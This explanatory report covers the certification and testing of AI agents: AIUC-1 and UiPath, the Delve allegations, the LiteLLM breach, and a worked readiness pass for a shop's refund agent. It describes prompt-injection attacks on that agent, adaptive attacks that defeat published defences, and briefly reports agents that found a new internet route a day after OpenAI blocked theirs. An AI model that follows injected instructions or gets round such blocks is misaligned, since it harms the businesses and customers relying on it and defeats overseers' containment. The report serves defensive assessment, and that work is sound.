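The published requirements also set no maximum attack success rate. Outsiders must test tool calls, and the supplier must record the results and its repairs, but a reader cannot tell how many successful attacks would make a supplier lose its certificate.

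### A certified product, as far as the public can follow it

UiPath, which sells office automation software, announced that its AI products, including Intelligent Extraction Processing, Agents and Autopilot, had achieved AIUC-1 certification. Schellman carried out the audit. Testers ran more than 2,000 risk scenarios, and the tests will continue every quarter.

The announcement omits the number of successful attacks, the faults UiPath had to fix, the model versions the testers used and the optional controls in place. If one scenario in twenty had ended badly, there would have been about 100 failures, but readers can't tell whether there were 100 or none. The scope is also unclear, because the announcement says the certified products "include" the three it names.

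UiPath refers readers to its online trust centre, which describes its security and certificates. Schellman's role includes detailed reporting, so a fuller account of the audit should exist, but a customer would need to get it from UiPath, and everybody else has to rely on the announcement. UiPath also helped to shape AIUC-1 as a "Founding Technical Contributor". Companies often help to write standards they later meet, and their experience can improve the standards, but they have little reason to propose a test that their own product would fail.

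UiPath claims that the certification "validates" that its agents operate safely and securely in real business environments. AIUC is more careful in its response to the Financial Stability Board, where it explains that certification ordinarily shows that a product meets specified criteria but does not guarantee safety. It adds that a supplier's certificate does not show that a particular customer has set up the product properly. For example, an online shop could buy a certified agent and give it a payment key with no spending limit.

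Rajiv Dattani, AIUC's co-founder, contributed to that response. Two months earlier, he said in an announcement by Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors, that auditors could now "confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy". Fieldguide's agents had just received the certificate, and its software also supports AIUC-1 audits. Buyers should rely on the later response, which is more careful.

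### Who pays, and the insurance

The supplier chooses its auditor from the firms that AIUC has accredited and pays for the certification, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate them, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

AIUC has a larger stake than the auditors. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the attacks and issues the certificates. It also sells insurance against losses caused by AI agents, and certification helps a company obtain that insurance. Zeltser cites Zack Korman, a critic of the scheme, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step.

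AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This is a good argument where it applies, since an insurer has to pay claims, whereas credit rating agencies did not have to repay investors when highly rated bonds failed. But it depends on AIUC bearing a substantial share of the losses itself rather than passing them to other insurers. It also doesn't apply to losses the policy excludes, or to companies that get certified without buying the insurance, because AIUC earns money from certifying them and pays no claims when their agents fail.

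AIUC discloses its commercial interest and tells regulators that certificates should never replace their own judgement. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". That warning applies to AIUC-1 too, because if AIUC's scenarios omit a kind of attack, every certified agent could be vulnerable to it at once.

### The allegations against Delve

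In March 2026 an anonymous author accused Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies prepare for security audits, of supplying fake compliance with SOC 2 and ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleged that the firm produced false evidence, wrote conclusions that auditors approved without proper checks, and skipped major requirements while telling clients that they fully complied. American Bazaar quotes a passage alleging that clients received "fabricated evidence of board meetings, tests, and processes that never happened".

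Delve denied the allegations. According to TechInformed, it said on 20 March that it does not carry out audits or issue fake reports. It said that only independent licensed auditors issue the final reports, and that clients can use an auditor from its network or find their own. On 24 March it offered clients free re-audits and independent penetration tests. Inc. reports that Delve attributed similarities between its clients' reports to standard industry templates. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the allegations "falsified" and "AI-generated", according to Infinity Compliance.

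These remain allegations. Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, had not verified them but thought they were specific enough to take seriously. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, which treats the accusations as fact, reports that Delve's backer Y Combinator cut ties with it and that a class action followed. Neither would prove the accusations. Inc. names the AI company Lovable among the clients moving to rival firms, but Lovable says it is not a Delve customer.

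Delve's reply does not fully answer the accusation. Even if an independent auditor signed every report, the auditor could have relied on false evidence or adopted conclusions that somebody else had written. Standard templates could explain why two reports describe the same tests in the same words, but they would be a poor explanation if two very different companies had reported identical results. The best way to settle the matter would be for another auditor to examine the original evidence. Re-auditing a client's present controls would be useful to the client but would not show whether last year's report was honest.

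Even if Delve did nothing dishonest, its auditor network creates a conflict of interest. An auditor that gets clients through a compliance firm has reason to avoid a difficult finding, since it could lose both the client and the firm's next referral. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that, if the certifications are flawed, legal liability may fall on the companies that relied on them.

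### LiteLLM

LiteLLM, which had used Delve, makes a gateway that lets a program send requests to AI models from many suppliers through one connection. A shop could use the gateway to switch its refund agent between models without rewriting the orchestration code. The gateway is a valuable target for attackers because it may have access to passwords and keys for several services.

In March 2026, LiteLLM's open-source version spread malicious code that stole login details from the systems where people had installed it. Apostol reports in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* that the code came in through a compromised dependency, outside software that LiteLLM relied on, and that the attack probably began with an earlier one on Trivy, a security scanner. TierZero, a software vendor, describes the weakness as an "unpinned" dependency in LiteLLM's build system, which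 meant that the build fetched whatever version was currently available instead of a fixed version that somebody had checked.

LiteLLM advertised SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certification. TechInformed found that the company offered the reports on request to customers on its enterprise plan. The malicious code was in the open-source version, which anyone could install without that plan. Many affected users may have seen the certification claim without being able to read the reports or check whether they covered the software they were using.

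The alleged faults in Delve's work may not have led to the attack. Nobody has shown that LiteLLM's own reports were unsound, and even sound reports might not have prevented the attack. TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* (2026) points out that SOC 2 is supposed to cover policies on software dependencies, but that malware can still get through.

A sound SOC 2 report would therefore have covered the subject but might not have revealed the weakness, because the auditor tests the controls that the company has described. If LiteLLM had a rule that every build must use fixed, approved versions, an auditor preparing a Type 2 report should have sampled some builds and might well have found the unpinned dependency. If its rule was only to scan dependencies for known flaws, LiteLLM could have passed honestly, and could even have shown its use of Trivy as evidence that the control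 was working. Such a scan would probably have missed malicious code that an attacker had just added.

A penetration test of LiteLLM's online service might also have missed the weakness, unless the build system was in scope. A white-box reviewer who read the build files could have spotted it quickly, because unpinned versions are easy to see.

AIUC-1 might not have caught it either. In the July release, scanning dependencies for known flaws and requiring digital signatures on software components are both optional. The standard is stricter about code that an agent writes for other people, for which the supplier should have safeguards against unpinned versions. AIUC could close this gap by applying the same rule to the supplier's own software.

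LiteLLM has since dropped Delve. TechCrunch's *Popular AI gateway startup LiteLLM ditches controversial startup Delve* reports that LiteLLM will seek new certification through Delve's competitor Vanta and choose an independent auditor. The new certification should remove doubts about who prepared the evidence, but it will make another such attack less likely only if LiteLLM also changes how it builds its software.

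### Whether buyers should want certificates

The best argument for certificates is that most buyers have no realistic alternative. A shop with ten employees can't assess three competing refund agents, but it can ask whether each supplier has met the July 2026 release of AIUC-1. One thorough assessment shared by a thousand customers also costs less than a thousand superficial ones. Suppliers must keep passing quarterly tests, so they can't prepare for one audit and then neglect the agent's behaviour for a year. Insurers could also push suppliers to certify by charging more to cover uncertified agents, and their claims records, which aren't public yet, might eventually show whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

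Comparing suppliers' certificates is fair only if the certificates cover similar things. Zeltser objects that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so each supplier decides which agent, tools and data to certify. One supplier might certify the agent that issues refunds, while its competitor certifies only an assistant that answers questions about opening hours. Both could advertise an AIUC-1 certificate.

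The main argument against certificates is that the client selects and pays the assessor. If an audit is too lenient, the supplier keeps its sales and the auditor keeps its client, while the shop and its customers bear much of the loss. AIUC-1 partly reduces this problem because AIUC runs the attacks itself, so the supplier can't choose an easy tester. AIUC also watches audit firms at work before fully accrediting them, as it did with Sensiba. But AIUC gains from issuing more certificates, and a single tester's blind spots affect every client. Competing testers might find different flaws, but they would also have a reason to compete on leniency.

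AIUC could reduce the conflict of interest by choosing auditors itself from its accredited list, so that no auditor depended on pleasing a client. It could also require suppliers to publish their audit scope, the number of attacks tested and the number that succeeded. Neither change would require a new law, unlike the statutory audits that some states are adopting.

*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports a partnership between AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), and *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes the result as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. This may help by bringing AIUC-1 closer to a profession with established rules on independence. However, the AICPA already governs SOC 2, so if the allegations about the SOC 2 reports of Delve's clients are true, its rules did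 not prevent those reports.

For now, the shop can use an AIUC-1 certificate to decide which suppliers to consider, then ask for the report behind it. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results as well as the annual report. The shop should also ask how many attacks succeeded and whether the supplier uses the optional sandbox and approval step. If the supplier won't answer, the shop should assume that a customer can hijack the agent, and should set the agent's refund limits in the payment service accordingly.

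## What a readiness pass before a pilot shows

Suppose the online shop builds its own refund agent and wants to try it on one refund request in twenty for four weeks. The shop's security team attacks a copy of the agent, with the payment service in test mode. The team counts an attempt as a success if the payment service records a refund that the customer was not due. None of the 400 attempts succeeds. The shop had made this the condition for a pilot, so the manager in charge signs a readiness pass.

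### What 400 failures rule out

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n separate attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Even a fairly weak agent will sometimes get through a test by luck. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With no successes in 400 attempts, the 95 per cent upper bound on the attack success rate is about 0.75 per cent. If the true rate were higher, the team would have had more than a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. The true rate could be zero, or it could be 0.5 per cent, in which case the team had about a 13 per cent chance of seeing no successes.

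Doctors face the same problem when a complication has not yet occurred. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a shortcut for estimating the upper limit on its rate, which is to divide 3 by the number of patients, provided there are more than 30. For the shop, 3/400 gives the same 0.75 per cent. A buyer can use the shortcut on a supplier's claims. If a supplier reports no successes in 50 attempts, that shows only that the rate is probably below 6 per cent.

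The bound assumes that the team would have noticed a success. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an automated test that reported many successful attacks, most of which turned out to be refusals that quoted the forbidden phrase. It estimates that simple pattern-matching scorers catch about 90 per cent of real successes but flag about 30 per cent of harmless replies, which would mean about 120 false alarms in 400 harmless replies. A team that used such a scorer and reported no successes must have dismissed every alarm, so an outsider should check some of the dismissals.

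Missed successes are worse, because if the scoring catches only half of them, the bound doubles to about 1.5 per cent. The shop mostly avoids this problem by counting payments instead of judging replies, but its count would miss other kinds of harm, such as a reply that contains another customer's address.

The team should also record near misses. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents, recommends basing release decisions on how an agent behaved along the way as well as on the outcome. Suppose that in 30 of the 400 attempts the model requested a wrong refund and the payment service refused it. No attack succeeded, but the attackers fooled the model 7.5 per cent of the time. The manager needs to know this, because relaxing the payment service's checks later would remove the only thing that stopped those 30 refunds.

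Failed test runs belong in the record too. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent has a 13 per cent chance of passing a single run. If the team makes ineffective changes after each failure and tries again, the chance of at least one clean run in five is just over 50 per cent. A manager who sees only the last run would wrongly assume it was the only one.

### Forty ideas in ten wordings

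The formula assumes that the 400 attempts are independent. But the team may have had only 40 ideas, such as a forged note from a manager or a false delivery report, and written each in ten wordings. If the agent resists the forged note because the shop's code never passes notes to the model, all ten wordings will fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, where ten wordings provide no more evidence than one, the team effectively has 40 attempts, and the bound rises to about 7 per cent.

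The right figure is probably somewhere between the two. *RedTeamCUA* (2025), a study of agents that operate a computer, ran each attack three times and found that some succeeded every time. CAISI saw a similar pattern when it repeated five attacks on an agent 25 times each. Repeated attempts at the same attack therefore tend to have the same result, though not always.

Survey statisticians deal with this by calculating an effective number of attempts, n / (1 + (m − 1)r), where n is the actual number of attempts, m is the number of wordings per idea, and r is the correlation between the results of those wordings. The correlation is 0 if the results are independent and 1 if the wordings always succeed or fail together. If r is 0.2, the 400 attempts count as about 143 independent ones and the bound is about 2 per cent. If r is 0.5, they count as about 73 and the bound is about 4 per cent.

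The team can't estimate r from its successes, because it had none, but the near misses could help. If the 30 wrong requests came from three ideas that fooled the model in all ten wordings, r is close to 1; it is much lower if they came from 25 different ideas. Without such evidence, the shop should quote both ends of the range, 0.75 and 7 per cent. It would learn more from testing another 40 ideas than from testing another 400 wordings of the old ones.

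### A thousand hostile inputs

Suppose the pilot attracts 50 hostile inputs. If it goes well and the agent begins serving every customer, the agent might receive 1,000 in a year. If each hostile input independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k inputs succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Attack success rate (p) | Chance of at least one success in 50 hostile inputs | In 1,000 hostile inputs |
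|---|---|---|
| 7.2% (bound if only the 40 ideas count) | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.75% (bound if all 400 attempts count) | 31% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 63% |
| 0.075% | 4% | 53% |

At a rate of 0.75 per cent, the shop should expect seven or eight successful attacks in the year. Even at a tenth of that rate, it is slightly more likely than not to suffer at least one. The shop's test is too small to show that the rate is that low. Showing that would take about 4,000 separate attempts without a success. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance of any success in the year is below 5 per cent, the team would need about 58,000. Few companies could run that many attempts, and almost none could think of that many different attacks.

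The figures for the two bounds are not forecasts. The 99.9 per cent figure assumes the true rate is as high as the test allows, which is unlikely. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in further calculations, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when people combine several of them.

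A forecast requires an assumption about which attack success rates were plausible before the test. If the shop assumes that every rate from 0 to 100 per cent was equally likely, 400 separate hostile inputs that all fail imply a 71 per cent chance of at least one success in the next 1,000. Another standard assumption, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100 per cent, implies 47 per cent. Neither assumption is clearly better, so the 2002 paper recommends stating and using what is already known about the risk. The shop could start from published results for similar agents and write down its assumption before the team begins.

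### Attackers who adapt

All these calculations assume that future attacks will resemble the team's attempts and that each has the same chance of success. This is reasonable for surgical complications, which do not adapt to the surgeon, but an attacker can read each reply and change her next attempt. Her chance of success might be zero for the first 50 messages and close to 100 per cent once she finds wording that works. She can then post it online, where hundreds of other customers can copy it.

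In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences against prompt injection and related attacks, adapting their methods to each one. Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but most failed more than 90 per cent of the time against the adapted attacks. Two of them tried to keep the model's attention on the user's instructions, one by marking off trusted text and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material. Known attacks on these two had succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, but an automated search that kept revising its attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. People in an online contest also defeated both, 265 times in one case and 178 in the other.

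If the shop's 400 attempts came from published collections, its result resembles the near-zero rates in the original papers. Training the model on those attacks may not help much. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that a model trained on known attacks may still fail against new ones, even in the same scenario.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with ample computing power and did not set out to measure how much effort it took to break each defence. Most dishonest customers will spend at most an evening on an attack, and many will paste in an old trick that the agent already resists. The average rate among real hostile inputs could therefore be lower than the rate in the team's test. Nobody can calculate from 400 failures how the two effects balance.

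The shop can at least make its own test adaptive. The testers would follow up any reply that suggested the agent was close to complying, and keep changing the attack instead of using a fixed list. They would report their effort as well as the count, for example that three experienced people worked for ten days without obtaining a wrong refund. Readers could then judge what sort of attacker would probably have failed too, though they would not have a percentage.

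### A clean report from outside

The shop now hires an outside firm, which reports no serious flaw. How much this should reassure the shop depends on how likely a serious flaw was before the assessment and how often the firm finds such flaws when they exist.

Suppose an agent had a 60 per cent chance of having a serious flaw before the test, and the firm finds 70 per cent of such flaws. Of 100 similar agents, 60 would have a serious flaw, and the firm would find it in 42 and miss it in 18. The 40 agents without one would also get clean reports, so 18 of the 58 agents with clean reports would have a serious flaw. A clean report would therefore lower the chance of a serious flaw from 60 per cent to about 31 per cent.

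The 60 per cent could come from the firm's records. If the firm finds serious flaws in 42 per cent of the agents it tests, and detects 70 per cent of the agents that have such flaws, the true share is 60 per cent. A client who looked only at the 42 per cent would underestimate the true share. The 70 per cent is harder to establish, because nobody has a list of the flaws that the firm missed in past work.

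The shop can estimate the firm's detection rate by planting known flaws in a copy of the system and counting how many the testers find, a technique mentioned in *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020). If the shop planted ten and the firm found seven, the firm's true detection rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 93 per cent, which puts the chance of a remaining serious flaw between about 9 and 49 per cent. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones, since the person who plants them has to think of them first.

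Access also affects the detection rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, and that testers often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources. If the shop let the firm see only what a customer sees, and this cut the firm's detection rate from 70 to 40 per cent, a clean report would leave a 47 per cent chance of a serious flaw. A clean report is therefore weaker evidence of security if the shop restricted access to get it.

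A second firm with the same detection rate would reduce the 31 per cent to about 12 per cent, but only if the two firms missed flaws for unrelated reasons. If both look for the same ten risks with the same tools, a second clean report lowers the figure by much less. For the same reason, the shop can't simply add the firm's attempts to its own 400. The outside test is most useful when it tries things the team did not think of.

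### Flaws that neither tester found

The two firms found no serious flaws, only smaller ones, such as outdated software and an approval screen that cuts off long messages. The first firm found 12 and the second found 10, with 4 in common, for a total of 18. The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many they missed. The second firm found 4 of the first firm's 12 flaws, or one in three. If it found the same share of all the flaws, there would be 30 in all, including 12 that neither firm found.

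The method comes from biology. In *The Undiscovered*, Geer (2015) explains it with frogs in a pond. A biologist catches some, marks and releases them, then catches a second batch. Geer recommends a corrected formula, (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, where n1 and n2 are the sizes of the two catches and m is the number caught both times. For the shop, this gives about 28 flaws in total, about 10 of them unfound. Both the simple and corrected estimates are very uncertain because the numbers are so small. If the firms had shared 5 flaws instead of 4, the simple method would give 7 unfound, and with 3 shared it would give 21.

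The estimate also assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, which usually makes it too low. Suppose the agent has 10 obvious flaws and 100 obscure ones. Each firm finds 6 of the obvious flaws, with about 4 in common. The first firm also finds 6 obscure flaws and the second finds 4, with almost no overlap. The totals are again 12 and 10 with about 4 in common, but that overlap mainly reflects how thoroughly the firms covered the obvious flaws, and about 92 of the agent's 110 flaws remain unfound.

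*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) found that researchers in the bug bounty programmes for the browsers Chromium and Firefox rediscovered some types of flaw significantly more often than others. They also rediscovered more severe flaws more often, so the unfound ones may be less serious on average. But those programmes pay more for severe flaws, and a tester on a flat fee has less reason to concentrate on them.

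The estimate is also too low if the second firm has seen the first one's report, or if both follow the same checklist. It can be too high if the firms divided the work. If one tested only the servers and the other only the model, they would find no flaws in common however thorough they were, and the simple formula would give no estimate, because it divides by the number of flaws both firms found.

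Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, doubts that such totals are useful. He argues from the theory of computing that the supply of undiscovered flaws is practically unlimited, so organisations should concentrate on quick repairs and on systems that can withstand a successful attack. For the shop, "12 unfound" is best read as the number of flaws that similar testers might still find in similar conditions. The shop should therefore expect more flaws, and even a low figure would not justify ending the search.

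The pass should also cover the 18 known flaws. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) recommends comparing the number of flaws an organisation has found with the number it has fixed at release. If the shop has fixed 15 of the 18, it has fixed 83 per cent and is knowingly starting the pilot with three unfixed. The paper notes that a flaw is equally useful to an attacker whether or not the organisation knows about it, but that knowing changes the organisation's legal position. The pass should describe the three unfixed flaws because the percentage alone can mislead. A shop whose testers found one flaw and fixed it would score 100 per cent.

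### Shadow running and a quiet pilot

Before the pilot, the shop can run the agent in shadow without risking any money. The agent receives copies of real refund requests and proposes actions that are not carried out. Staff handle the requests as usual, then compare their decisions with the agent's. If the agent makes no mistakes on 3,000 ordinary requests, its error rate on such requests is probably below 0.1 per cent.

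A shadow run gives little evidence of how the agent would handle attacks. Few of the 3,000 requests will be hostile, and attackers can't refine their attempts because they get no response from the agent. The agent also never receives the result of a real payment, which might change what it does next, so a request that takes several steps may go differently in the pilot.

The pilot puts the agent in real use, but on a small scale. If each hostile input has a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding and 50 arrive during the pilot, the shop has about a 5 per cent chance of seeing a successful attack. In a year of full service, the same agent would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing one, the pilot would need about 3,000 hostile inputs, which would take more than four years at 50 every four weeks.

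A quiet pilot may also include attacks that nobody noticed. In the Gray Swan contest, most successful attacks had to hide the harmful action from the user, and a real thief has the same incentive. Some fraudsters may not have heard of the agent yet, or may wait until it handles more money. If the shop counts all 2,000 pilot customers as evidence of security, it will overestimate how secure the agent is, because customers who never tried to cheat it did not test its defenses.

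The shop can improve on this by having its team keep attacking the agent during the pilot, using test accounts whose refunds go back to the shop. If each attack has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, 500 attempts have a 39 per cent chance of producing at least one success. Otherwise, a pilot is best for checking how the agent copes with ordinary customers, whether staff keep up with approvals, and whether the logs and stop switch work with real traffic.

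### Capping the loss

These tests can't show with much confidence how low p is, so the shop should limit what a successful attack can take. Suppose the refund tool can pay out any amount and the shop's account holds £30,000. If p is 0.75 per cent and 50 hostile inputs arrive, the expected number of successes is 0.375. If each success could empty the account, the expected loss would be about £11,000. If the payment service itself refuses any automatic refund above £50, the expected loss falls to about £19, even though the model is just as easy to fool.

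Even if all 50 attacks succeed, the shop loses only £2,500. It also needs a limit on total automatic refunds, because an attacker who finds a method that works will not stop at 50. The payment service could stop automatic refunds once they reach £2,000 during the pilot, after which staff must approve every one. This caps losses from automatic refunds at £2,000, whatever p is and however many attacks arrive.

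Limits like these work because ordinary code enforces them. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which an automated attacker adapted over hundreds of rounds against nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was a check in the application's code, which examined each reply before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Code can recognise leaked secrets relatively easily if the developer knows in advance what they look like. It can also easily check refund amounts, but it can't easily tell whether a customer's kettle was really cracked.

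Testing a limit is also simpler than testing a model. The team can bypass the agent and directly ask the payment service for £51, a second refund on the same order, or a refund on somebody else's order. It should also send two requests at once, because some software checks a limit before it has recorded the previous payment. Each request should fail every time, so one success proves a fault, and the team does not need to estimate a failure rate. Like any other part of the shop's software, the limit could still have a fault that no test revealed.

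A vandal could use up the £2,000 cap in one afternoon, and honest customers would then have to wait for staff. The cap also does nothing to protect customers' addresses, so the order tool should return only the current customer's order, and the email tool should send only to the address on that order. The shop needs a limit of this kind for each harm it wants to rule out.

### What FedRAMP Ready did not authorise

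FedRAMP, the US government programme that sets the rules for assessing the cloud services agencies rent, had a formal version of the readiness pass called FedRAMP Ready. A provider hired a recognised outside assessor to examine its service, and FedRAMP reviewed the assessor's report. According to FedRAMP's *Preparation*, a page now kept for reference, the status meant that the assessor considered the provider fully ready to pursue certification and likely to achieve it.

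FedRAMP's *3PAO Readiness Assessment Report Guide* (2022) told assessors to warn their clients that the assessment did not guarantee authorisation. Assessors had to verify that the service's technical protections were in place, but did not have to carry out a penetration test. They could instead rely on an earlier test or an expert review of the design and settings. Schellman, which carries out these assessments, says that a readiness report for a moderate-impact system covers about a third of the controls in a full assessment. The readiness status expired after a year, and FedRAMP cautioned that a service approved once might not be approved again.

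FedRAMP Ready did not authorise any agency to use the service. The agency still had to assess its own use and accept the remaining risk. But the shop's pass combines the evidence and the permission in one document, so a manager can easily take "the team found no successful attack" to mean "the agent may handle refunds". The shop could separate them by having the testers sign the findings and the manager sign the decision.

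FedRAMP has now retired the status. FedRAMP's *Important Dates for the Consolidated Rules for 2026* gives 28 July 2026 as the last day for submissions and directs providers to an entry-level certification called Class A. Under rules FedRAMP (2026) published in June, a provider can apply for Class A with an outside report from the past 12 months, such as a SOC 2 Type 2 report. Providers can choose whether to have a FedRAMP-recognised assessor check the application. SOC 2 does not normally cover prompt injection, so a service could hold Class A even if no outsider had ever tried to hijack its agent. FedRAMP says the classes show the depth of information available to agencies and do not rate a product's security.

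FedRAMP introduced this path partly because, as it acknowledges, agencies had been running their own pilot authorisations outside its process. Its agency guidance, *Initial Agency Authorization*, allows a short pilot where agency policy permits, using only public or similarly low-risk information. The agency must set the users, data, duration, prohibited uses and exit criteria beforehand, and all other legal requirements still apply. Most of these conditions would also suit the shop. It can't restrict itself to public information, because refunds involve real customers and money, so it has to rely more on its payment limits.

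### When to test again

A pass covers only one version of the agent. If the model supplier releases a new version halfway through the pilot, all 400 of the shop's attempts will have been on the old model. Rerunning the old attacks is worthwhile but not enough, because the model in NIST's hijacking study resisted old attacks far better than new ones written for it.

FedRAMP lets a recognised assessor update an independent assessment by reviewing only what has changed, unless the assessment is more than nine months old. This works well for servers, where engineers can list the changes, but badly for a new model, because a supplier's release notes can't list every change in behaviour. The shop should decide in advance which changes invalidate the readiness pass and what the team must repeat.

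| Change | What the shop can no longer rely on | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or standing instructions | All results that depend on the model's behaviour | New attacks written for this version, then the old ones |
| New tool or wider permission | The limit on losses, and any result that assumed the old permissions | The tool directly, then attacks that try to use it |
| New material for the agent to read, such as product reviews | The claim that the team covered every way in | Attacks hidden in that material |
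| Change to the payment service or approval screen | The cap, or the staff's ability to spot a bad request | Requests that break each limit, and misleading approvals |
| Repair of a flaw | The earlier result for the repaired part | The original attack, new wordings, and other routes to the same harm |
| A successful attack during the pilot | The whole pass | The cause and the repair, before the pilot resumes |

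The last two rows are the easiest to get wrong under pressure. In July 2026 OpenAI blocked the route its agents had used to reach the internet and resumed its evaluations. The agents found another route within a day. The shop should therefore ask someone who did not make the repair to look for other ways to get the same wrong refund.

A small change can matter as much as a new model. If an engineer raises the automatic limit from £50 to £500 to reduce the staff's workload, the agent will behave the same in most tests, but each successful attack can cost ten times as much. The 400 attempts are still valid evidence about the model, but the figure for the maximum loss is out of date.

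### What the shop can say

With the evidence described above, the pass supports these statements:

- On the stated dates, the shop's team made 400 attempts, based on 40 ideas, on a named version of the agent, and obtained no wrong refund.
- For attacks like those, the success rate is probably below 0.75 per cent if all the attempts count separately, and below about 7 per cent if only the ideas do.
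- Two outside firms, with the access described in their reports, found no serious flaw and 18 smaller ones, of which the shop has fixed 15.
- The payment service refused every direct request that broke its limits, so automatic refunds during the pilot should not exceed £2,000 in total.
- A named manager has accepted the remaining risk for four weeks and one refund request in twenty.

It does not support these:

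- Customers cannot hijack the agent, or its attack success rate is zero.
- The agent has no serious flaws, or only about 12 unfound flaws of any kind.
- A patient attacker who adapts would fail as often as the shop's team did.
- A quiet pilot would show that the agent is safe to offer to every customer.
- Parts that nobody tested, such as the model supplier's servers, are secure.
- The results still hold after the supplier changes the model, even if it describes the change as minor.
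- The £2,000 limit still holds after the shop adds a tool that can issue vouchers, or gives the payment key permission to pay suppliers.

An honest pass for this pilot could read as follows:

> The shop approves a pilot of refund agent 1.4, using the model version and instructions listed in the appendix, from 2 to 29 March. The agent will handle one refund request in twenty. Our security team tried 400 times to obtain a wrong refund, using 40 ideas in ten wordings each, and never succeeded. In 30 of those attempts the model requested a wrong refund and the payment service refused it, so we are relying on the payment service. This was the team's only full test run, and a determined attacker might still succeed. Two outside firms found no serious flaws and 18 smaller ones, of which we have fixed 15. Three remain: the approval screen cuts off long messages, the log omits some refused requests,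 and one internal server runs outdated software. Staff will read the full message before approving a refund, and we will fix all three flaws before any wider launch. Nobody tested the model supplier's servers. The payment service limits automatic refunds to £50 each and £2,000 in total. The agent can read only the current customer's order and can email only that customer. The duty manager can stop the agent at any time. This approval ends on 29 March, or sooner if we change the model, instructions, tools, permissions or payment limits, or if anyone obtains a wrong refund by deceiving the agent. A wider launch needs a new decision, and a pilot without incidents will not be enough to justify it.
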